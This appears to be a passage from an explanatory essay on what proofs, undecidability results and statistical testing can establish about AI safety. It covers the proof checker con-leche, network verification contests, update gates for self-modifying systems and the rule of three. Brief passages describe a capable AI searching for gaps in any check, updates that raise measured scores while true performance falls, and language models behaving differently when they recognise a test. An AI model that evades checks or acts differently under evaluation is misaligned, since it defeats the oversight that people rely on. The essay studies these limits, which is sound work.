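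Joachim Breitner supervised Anthropic's Claude models while they wrote a proof checker called con-leche and proved that it could not accept a proof of a false statement. It can check the whole of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. Its users still have to trust that set theory is consistent, which the proof assumes, and that the compiler used to turn con-leche into a running program works correctly (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). To guard against compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version carries out the same procedure. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a fault.

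The proof of con-leche also had to pass Lean's official kernel, the program whose faults had prompted the work. Con-leche would be unsound only if its proof happened to trigger a fault in the kernel, so this check is less circular than it sounds. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless asked to, but an operator with a checker proved sound does not have to depend on the agent's good behaviour.

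### What can be proved about a trained network

Verifying a trained network is harder, because people usually train one when they cannot write down what it should do. Nobody has an exact definition of a photograph of a cat. Researchers therefore prove something narrower, most often that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Let *f*ⱼ(*x*) be the network's score for answer *j* on input *x*, and let *c* be the answer it gives. The network is robust at *x* if, for every other answer *j*,

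*f*_c(*x*′) > *f*ⱼ(*x*′) for every *x*′ with |*x*′ₖ − *x*ₖ| ≤ ε for all *k*

where *k* runs over the numbers that make up the input and ε is the largest change to any of them.

Suppose a very small network scores loan applicants by their income *x*₁ and debts *x*₂, in tens of thousands of pounds:

score = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) − max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 3)

The bank approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1. If the income and debts may each be wrong by up to 0.1, the first term lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. The score must then be at least 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, so this one calculation proves that the decision stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs within that margin of error.

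The bound is below the true minimum of 0.8 because it combines the first term's smallest value, which occurs at the lowest income, with the second term's largest value, which occurs at the highest. If the bank required a score above 0.65, this method would fail to prove that the score always meets the requirement, even though it does. Splitting each range in half and treating the four combinations separately raises the bound to 0.7, which is enough. But a small colour picture has 3,072 numbers, so halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² cases. Practical tools use tighter bounds and split ranges only where it helps.

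These tools compete in a yearly contest. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violated it. It proved all 18 properties set for the largest network, which classified photographs and had 138 million parameters, though some concerned a change to a single pixel. Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The networks in the transformer problem set had at most 76,000 parameters, and the designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

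| Network and permitted change in each colour value | Right on test pictures | Right, and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, 2 parts in 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider network, 2 parts in 255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Smaller network, 8 parts in 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider network, 8 parts in 255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

All four networks in the table sort small pictures into ten classes, and their developers trained them to be easy to verify. The networks trained to withstand larger changes make many more mistakes on ordinary pictures. An operator who insists on a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate system. A network can also be robust without being correct, since it can give the same wrong answer to a picture and to every slightly changed version of it.

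Another set of problems involved text, including questions to a chatbot about whether it was human. A language model had turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters classified the list. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662. The proofs cover only the small network and assume, among other things, that the language model gave similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

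Verifiers can also produce wrong results. The contest recorded 94 results from a tool called NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. A false claim of proof is caught only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. Many tools also calculate as if the network used exact numbers, although real networks round them, a gap like the 32-bit limit in the bank's program. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that others can check. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written with Claude in two months and had no recorded errors, but that test result doesn't certify that the tool is error-free.

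### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme needs a world model that predicts how an AI system's actions would affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may give a probability instead of a certainty, for instance a less than one in a million chance of an unacceptable effect.

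Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call such proposals speculative. They argue that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of a system's inner workings, which developers of trained models don't have. They propose putting less trust in the model and surrounding it with guards, simpler systems that block dangerous actions. For example, a bank could let a model propose payments and have a short, verified program stop any above £10,000. This check would work without any information about why the model proposed a payment. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that many guards would themselves need AI, since a guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles.

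A verifier could check each plan an AI system proposes without having to understand the network that produced it. The proof would still apply to the real world only if the world model it relied on were accurate enough. For a payment limit, that model is simple arithmetic, but for a new drug it would have to include much of human biology.

Since 2024 the verifier has become the most plausible part of the scheme. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI systems can produce enormous certificates, and con-leche shows that they can help build trustworthy checkers. But proving the Riemann hypothesis required no world model, and mathematicians had agreed on its statement long before anyone proved it.

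### What to prove about an economy

Of the problems in the contest, running an electricity grid is the closest to the Machines' task. A neural network predicts how much power each generator should supply, and the tools try to prove that its answers at least approximately meet four kinds of limit. The power arriving at each junction must equal the power leaving, the lines must not carry too much, and the generators and voltages must stay within their ranges. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tool proved 62 of the 69 properties, found violations of six and left one undecided. The proofs do not cover the cost of the power or who should lose it in a shortage.

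An engineer could write similar conditions for Byerley's world economy. For each product,

0 ≤ stock + output − use ≤ storage limit

A proof that a Machine's plans always satisfied this condition would usefully rule out plans that used steel nobody had made, but it would not rule out World Steel's surplus. The "use" in a plan is a forecast of what builders and shipyards will buy, so the proof would depend on a model of how they behave. A plan in which nobody makes or uses anything also satisfies the condition if the existing stock fits in the warehouses.

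To exclude that plan, somebody has to specify how much people should have. Byerley wants to avoid unemployment, over-production and shortages, but in some years no plan may avoid all three. A mathematician could prove that no such plan exists, but could not decide which of the three problems to accept.

Everyone in the story seems to accept the First Law as a specification, but on Calvin's theory the Machines have reworded it to protect humanity as a whole. Making Villafranca lose his job on the canal violates the original wording, but the new wording may require it. A proof checker could accept a valid proof for either version, so Byerley would have to know which one U.S. Robots had given the checker.

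## What no checking procedure can decide

A proof of correctness covers only one system, and someone has to find the proof. Operators would rather have a single procedure that could correctly determine, in a finite time, whether any given program is safe. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no such procedure can exist. Since 2025, several writers have drawn on that result to make the much stronger claim that nobody can ever verify advanced AI.

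### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell which, given a program and its input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and does the following:

1. Run the checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input.
2. If the checker answers that it would halt, loop for ever.
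3. If the checker answers that it would run for ever, halt.

When G is given its own code, it loops for ever if the checker answers that G halts, and halts if the checker answers that G runs for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. Alan Turing proved this in 1936.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm that a program never halts in every case where that is true. If such a procedure existed, one could run it alongside any program and wait for one of the two to finish. This would eventually show whether the program halts, which Turing proved no single procedure can determine for all programs.

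In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost everything else one might want to know about a program. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to how a program is written. For example, a checker can easily tell whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains an instruction for making payments.

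Suppose a bank must never run a program that empties its main account, and somebody submits a program that runs some other program until it halts, then empties the account. The submitted program is safe exactly when the other program never halts, because then it never reaches the second step. A checker that recognised every safe program, and no unsafe ones, could therefore also be used to recognise every program that runs for ever.

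*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so nobody knows whether the program is safe, even though it is only a few lines long and easy to read.

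### What evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who must back every verdict with a certificate, and considers three requirements for a program. It must never perform a forbidden action, it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, and it must eventually answer every request.

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
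|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, within a fixed time and for a fixed number of requests | Yes | Yes, but sometimes only by running the program for nearly the whole time |

If a program violates the prohibition, a finite record can show the step at which it did. No record of a program's past steps can show that it will never violate the prohibition, because the next step might. Some safe programs can be certified in another way, for example because they contain no payment instruction. But any set of certificates that covers every safe program also covers an unsafe one.

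A leaked secret is obvious if the two versions of the report differ on the same line. It is harder to detect if one version has ten lines so far and the other has nine. If the second version never gets its tenth line, the difference reveals the secret. If that run is merely slower, there is no leak, and waiting longer may never show which is the case. Checking that the program answers every request is no easier. An answer to one customer today is no evidence that the next will get one, and the program may still answer tomorrow a request it has left unanswered today.

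Pérez-Acle finds the same rule behind all three cases, which is that evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can settle it. He advises people who write requirements to ask for something the program visibly does, such as recording a signed approval before it acts, since nothing the program does later can undo that.

Adding more rules doesn't help. For any set of rules that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, only slightly longer than the checker, that the rules cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rules would have certified an unsafe program, which they never do. So there is no certificate, and the program is safe because it searches forever without performing the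 forbidden action.

### Time limits and finite machines

No real program runs for ever. If a bank stops every program after a million steps, a checker can run each one in isolation for that long and see whether it does anything forbidden. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be both always right and always much faster than this. Suppose a checker gives its verdict within a thousand steps. Somebody can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise stops. The program gets the verdict with most of its million steps left, so it can always make the verdict wrong. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes use the whole time limit, apart from a constant factor for the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.

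Real machines also have finite memory. A machine with *m* bits of memory and no further input has at most 2*ᵐ* states, and once it returns to an earlier state it will repeat the same loop forever. Running it for 2*ᵐ* steps would settle whether it ever does the forbidden thing. For 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. So the objection is correct that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to any computer a bank could buy, but it doesn't give the bank a general checker it could use.

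### Random programs and hostile ones

The programs in these proofs are unusual, because each has to be designed around a particular puzzle or checker. Pérez-Acle tested more ordinary programs by generating 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He left those whose behaviour he could not settle out of the error counts. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test of the first 8 steps of each program's run missed none of the unsafe programs of the shortest length, but 30.2 percent of those of the longest. For the longest programs, the miss rate fell to 2.9 percent with 16 steps and 0.2 percent with 32. With 64 steps the test missed two programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none.

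One kind of error persisted however long the confidentiality test ran. Between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the programs that kept their secret failed the test, depending on their length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless report for both secrets, but at different speeds.

The results were very different when eight gatekeepers were tested, at eight time limits, against programs written to defeat them. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps.

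The obstruction therefore comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, at least when "typical" means short random programs, which may not resemble the code that people and AI models write. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that the worst case is the one that matters for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong objective will search for the gaps in any check. This concern is reasonable when an AI model writes the programs and can predict the checker's verdicts. But a hostile program can force an error only from a checker that must give a verdict on every program.

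### Refusing what nobody has proved safe

A gatekeeper may instead refuse every program it cannot prove safe. A hostile program then gains nothing, and the cost is that the gatekeeper also turns away some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle states exactly when this is good enough. Let O be the programs the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, P all the permitted programs, and A those it actually admits. It needs

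O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when there is some such A whose members a procedure can recognise. It doesn't have to recognise every member of P.

Designers can make programs easy to check by restricting the language they are written in. A bank that needs programs to calculate repayments and draft letters could require a language that has no payment instruction and in which every loop stops after a fixed number of rounds. A checker could then establish that a program will finish and make no payments by confirming that it is written in that language. The verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of the Linux operating system, also accepts only programs it can prove safe.

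How many programs cautious methods leave undecided, and how many safe systems they reject, depends on the requirement and on how crude the rules are. Pérez-Acle tried cautious methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. For the prohibition, they reached a verdict on 98.2 percent of the programs. For confidentiality, they reached one on only 42.6 percent of the programs he could classify. None of the verdicts was wrong. A much cruder rule, which accepted only systems that contained no forbidden action, accepted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five.

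A trained network that scores loan applicants does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each one, so it always halts. Verifying it is hard because checking so many cases takes a lot of computation, not because the problem is undecidable. The halting problem becomes relevant again if a bank lets an AI agent write and run its own programs.

### Systems that change themselves

A check on one version of a system may not cover the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the change will leave its safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status is itself a property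 of what the program does.

That part is sound, but his own example of a suitable rule contradicts his next conclusion, that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. In the example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule removes all its answers except the one for input 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so a procedure that always replies "unsafe" is correct every time.

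He also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. This fails too. Take programs that give numerical answers *a*, *b* and *c* to three questions, and call a program safe if *a* is 0. Let each self-modification replace the answers as follows:

*a* → *a* + *c*,  *b* → *b* + 1,  *c* → *c*

A program that starts with the answers 0, 0 and 1 is safe now and unsafe after one step, so this rule meets Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. A program that starts with 0, 0 and 0 gives a new answer to the second question after every step, but *a* stays at 0 because *c* does. That short argument is enough to certify all of the program's infinitely many versions. No procedure could do the same for every program, since it may be impossible to work out a program's third answer, but an operator only has to certify the system it runs.

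Gumbau Mezquita accepts some of this. He writes that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular one ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate that approves or rejects updates to an AI agent. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, because for any gate, someone can construct an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Letting the gate decide partly at random does not help. A gate that runs each update for a fixed time and considers a finite list of proposals can accept every improvement and nothing else, but only if improvement means a higher score on what it measures in that time. Moser and colleagues then construct a series of updates in which that score rises at every step while the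 system's true performance falls. A developer could therefore truthfully report a higher score for every release while the system got steadily worse.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes a gate that refuses some safe improvements in order to avoid accepting unsafe changes. Suppose that changing a model's weights by a distance *d* can alter its behaviour by at most *L* × *d*, and that its present behaviour is a margin *m* away from anything unsafe. Every change smaller than *m*/*L* is then safe. With a margin of 2 and *L* equal to 10, the gate can accept all changes smaller than 0.2 without risk and refuse the rest. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable numbers, and the gate accepted about 35 percent of the safe changes. However, *L* was estimated in this test, and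 the gate was only free of risk if that estimate was high enough. When Scrivens used a guaranteed bound instead, the method covered only 17,408 numbers.

### One general system supervising another

Gumbau Mezquita argues that if no simple checker can judge a general AI system, having a second general system check it only moves the problem. A supervisor able to understand everything the first system might do would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and however many levels an operator added, nobody would have checked the top one.

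His proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, which an operator can prevent by freezing the supervisor's code. It also assumes that the supervisor must determine on its own whether the other system is safe. If the supervised system must supply a certificate, the checker can be far simpler than the system it checks. In Sutherland's checks, nanoda accepted the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it could never have found itself. Gumbau Mezquita objects that requiring certificates would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. He is right, but this excess caution does not create an endless regress.

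Some judgements, such as whether a research proposal is any good, come with no certificate to check. A supervisor needs to be capable to assess them, and it may share the mistakes of the system it supervises. This serious problem would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

### Gödel, Löb and self-certification

Silver might instead have offered the Machines' own proof that they were reliable. Two theorems of logic limit what such a proof could achieve. Both concern a formal system T that includes basic arithmetic and consists of axioms that a program can list and rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that if T is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then T cannot prove its own consistency.

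Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Write □P for the statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem is:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Gödel's theorem follows if P is the statement 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. If T could prove its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent.

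If a machine and the successor it designs both reason in the formal system T, the machine cannot prove in T that everything its successor proves is true. It can still check the successor's proofs one at a time or rely on a stronger system, but someone would then have to trust the stronger system.

Neither theorem implies that an AI system contains faults, or prevents T from proving that a particular program, even the one running the machine, meets its specification. Breitner had to assume that set theory is consistent to prove his proof checker sound, and by Gödel's theorem some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A consistency proof from T itself would give little assurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency.

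These theorems do not support Silver's remark that no human could check the Machines. They apply to anyone who reasons in T. Turing's result applies to every mechanical procedure, so if a positronic brain works by computation, it could not decide every case either.

### Which stronger claims survive

Yao's paper presents five mathematical "pillars of impossibility". One is a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof holds for perfect safety. Yao extends it to systems that may fail occasionally, but the extension works only if the permitted failure rate is below 2⁻*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of bits in the input. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion. For inputs of 30 bits or more, that rate is above the limit, so the extension does not apply. Shorter inputs have at most about 537 million possible values,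 and a computer can try them all.

The argument also depends on the claim that safe settings of a network's weights have "measure zero", so that someone choosing weights at random would have no chance of finding one. The proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights. If the margin at one setting exceeds the required minimum, it therefore also exceeds it at all settings close enough to that one, and these safe settings fill a region with nonzero volume. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them, or 0.372 percent, met a looser standard of safety, so policies that meet that standard are rare but do not have measure zero.

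In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) uses K(*x*), the length of the shortest program that prints a string *x*. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system and any large enough *n*, the system cannot prove a statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and K(*x*) is greater than *n*". If it could, a short program could search the system's proofs for such a statement and print its *x*, which would contradict the claim that *x* has no short program. The result is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem with a clause about the policy added.

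Hasan wrongly infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The system cannot prove that *x* is both compliant and complex, but it may easily prove that *x* is compliant. If the policy caps payments at £10,000, a checker only has to read the amount, even if the record also contains a million random digits. Hasan's advice to attach a proof of compliance to each case is good, but it would be useless for complex cases if the inference were correct, because a fixed verifier must be able to accept those proofs.

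The most careful of the three is Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

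The proof uses a program, D, that takes as input a program P and a record of the AI system's work. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, D runs P on the same inputs and returns something different from P's answer. Otherwise D stops at once. If the AI system is accurate, D always halts, because it runs P only when P halts. But if the AI system ever reached the verdict that D always halts, someone could give D its own code and the record of that verdict, and D would have to return an answer different from its own. So an accurate AI system can never give this verdict, although anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that D always halts.

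The theorem holds, but it depends heavily on the definitions. The people's advantage comes from assuming that the system is accurate, and their proof fails if it isn't. Under this definition, a system also falls short of human level if it misses a single problem, though Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it might still solve a vast number of others. A bank would be entirely satisfied with a system that replied "don't know" to this one program and was right whenever it gave an answer.

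## How much testing and experience can show

An operator who cannot get a proof can still run the system many times and count the failures. Even a long run with no failures, the best possible outcome, limits the system's failure rate less tightly than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a bank checks 3,000 of its system's loan decisions and finds nothing wrong. If each decision fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For 3,000 decisions, that chance is about 1 in 400 if the failure rate is 0.2 percent, and 74 percent if the rate is 0.01 percent. So the bank can more or less rule out the higher rate but not the lower one.

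Statisticians usually put the limit at the rate that would produce a clean run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 correct decisions, the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The 95 percent means that the method would wrongly pass a worse system less than 5 percent of the time, not that this system has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

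For a system that makes a million decisions a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows 1,000 wrong decisions daily. To claim no more than one a day, the bank needs 3 million correct decisions in a row, which takes the system three days. To claim no more than one a year, it needs three years without a wrong decision. Somebody also has to mark every decision right or wrong, which may be impossible without a test oracle. If a clerk could mark each decision in five minutes, 3 million would keep about 150 clerks busy for a year.

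### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft makers commonly have to show that a critical system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out how long a test would take if the permitted risk of failure was one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running day and night, the testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

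They also considered whether programmers could repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

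Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, as Littlewood and Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company that ran such a program on 10,000 computers would still see an error from each of those faults about twice a year.

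Systems that make few decisions and that testers can run quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers would wait an average of 16 days for a failure at the aircraft standard. They set this case aside because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.

Faster computers have since made more of this testing practical. A proposed British nuclear reactor needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, that takes 3 billion simulated demands, which 100 computers could run in about five weeks at a tenth of a second each. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the oracle recognises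 every failure. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the oracle misses an important kind of failure, more simulated demands will not remove that doubt. They also denied having proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect.

### An even chance of as long again

The rule of three does not give the chance that a system will keep working. For that, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule. Suppose the system fails at an unknown but constant rate λ, so that its chance of surviving a further *t* hours is *e*^(−λ*t*), and suppose the assessor starts by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, averaging that chance over the values of λ that remain plausible gives

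P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, and one chance in ten of running another 9,000. An assessor with no other evidence would have to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of running another billion.

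Littlewood and Strigini left open the possibility of very reliable software. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But that record came from years of use in many places. Before a system goes into use, an assessor who wants that much confidence has to get most of it from sources other than testing.

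### Driving to safety

American drivers had 1.09 fatal injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives the answer:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Real cars will eventually be involved in deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far they would have to drive to measure the death rate to within 20 percent. That takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, whatever the rate is. At the human rate, the same fleet would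 have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

Derek Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called the 400 years "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. He is right that this many cars would need less time, but a company would have to put them on the road before it had the evidence.

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The distance alone doesn't satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that nobody died and that the system stayed the same throughout. Less serious failures are common enough to measure over far fewer miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of these miles and found 1.28 crashes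 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 at the human rate, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### Using other evidence as well

Engineers already have some confidence in a car before they put it on the road, perhaps from the developer's record, a proof or the simplicity of the design. Lorenzo Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

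A good record is worth less than it seems. If a developer's last *n* systems all met their requirements, and an assessor knew nothing else, the chance that the next one will is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini think even that is optimistic, since the new system may differ from the old ones in some important way. Silver could not claim 92 percent for the ten steps that led to the Machines unless somebody had checked the brain produced at each step.

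Proof and simplicity can justify much more confidence, because they are reasons to think that a system may be perfect. It is still difficult to say exactly how likely every possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only part of this, such as the probability θ that the system never fails, and assumes the worst about the rest. The worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate *q*. After *n* correct decisions,

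P(next decision fails) = (1 − θ) × *q*(1 − *q*)*ⁿ* / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*]

If *q* is very small, the next decision will probably be right. If *q* is large, the system would probably have failed already. The most damaging value lies in between, and whatever it is, the result cannot exceed

(1 − θ) / (θ × *e* × *n*), where *e* ≈ 2.718

After the bank's 3,000 correct decisions, a θ of 90 percent limits the risk of an error on the next decision to about 1 in 73,000, and a θ of 50 percent limits it to about 1 in 8,000. Someone with no prior knowledge would put the risk at about 1 in 3,000. Good prior evidence therefore helps a great deal, but the operator needs more than a developer's assurance to believe the 90 percent figure.

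Stress testing is another way to learn more from each test. A bridge that holds twice its permitted load will almost certainly hold the permitted load, because heavier loads strain it in the same way as lighter ones. Software has no equally dependable measure of strain. A program that handles ten times its usual number of applications may still fail on 29 February. Stress tests are therefore better for finding faults than for calculating failure rates.

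A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so a question that gets a harmless answer on one attempt might get a dangerous one once in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated this probability for each question in a sample and found that the highest value rose predictably as the sample grew. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions gets a dangerous answer once in 10⁸ attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10⁴. If every tenfold increase in the sample halves the exponent, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will get a dangerous answer once in 10² (100) attempts.

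Jones and colleagues used such trends to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. For language models, this is the most promising way around the limit set by the rule of three, because testers can learn something even when every answer was harmless. But they have to decide in advance which bad answers to look for, and the forecast holds only if the trend continues.

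### Assumptions that fail for AI systems

All of these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose 1 percent of the bank's real applications come from farmers, the 3,000 test cases included none, and the system gets half of the farmers' applications wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, five times the limit that the rule of three gave. Waymo's results also varied by place. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers in Austin but lower in the other three cities in the insurance study. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on country lanes. Some language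 models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

The trials also have to be independent. If the bank makes its 3,000 test cases by rewording 30 applications 100 times each, and the system treats all versions of an application alike, the bank has run only 30 independent trials. The rule of three then gives a limit of 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Failures in use can also come in groups. A system that averages one wrong decision a day may make none for a year and then 365 in one afternoon, when a new kind of application arrives.

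Finally, the system has to stay the same, but developers often update AI models. Even a repair can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. They saw no way to regain full confidence except another long run without failures. If the bank's developer updates the model every month, each version makes about 30 million decisions. Even if staff checked them all and found no failures, the bank could claim only that the version failed at most once in 10 million decisions, or about once every ten days, and by then the next version would be in use.

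Evidence gathered before an update keeps some of its value afterward. If each update has a 5 percent chance of adding a serious fault, then after one update the system probably still deserves most of the confidence it had earned. After twelve updates, though, the chance that none of them added a serious fault is only 54 percent.

### Detecting a decline

The obvious precaution is to give the old and new versions the same kind of test. Suppose the old version gets 80 percent of tasks right and the new one 77 percent. In a system that makes a million decisions a day, this means 30,000 more wrong ones. The number of tasks each version needs is approximately

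*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

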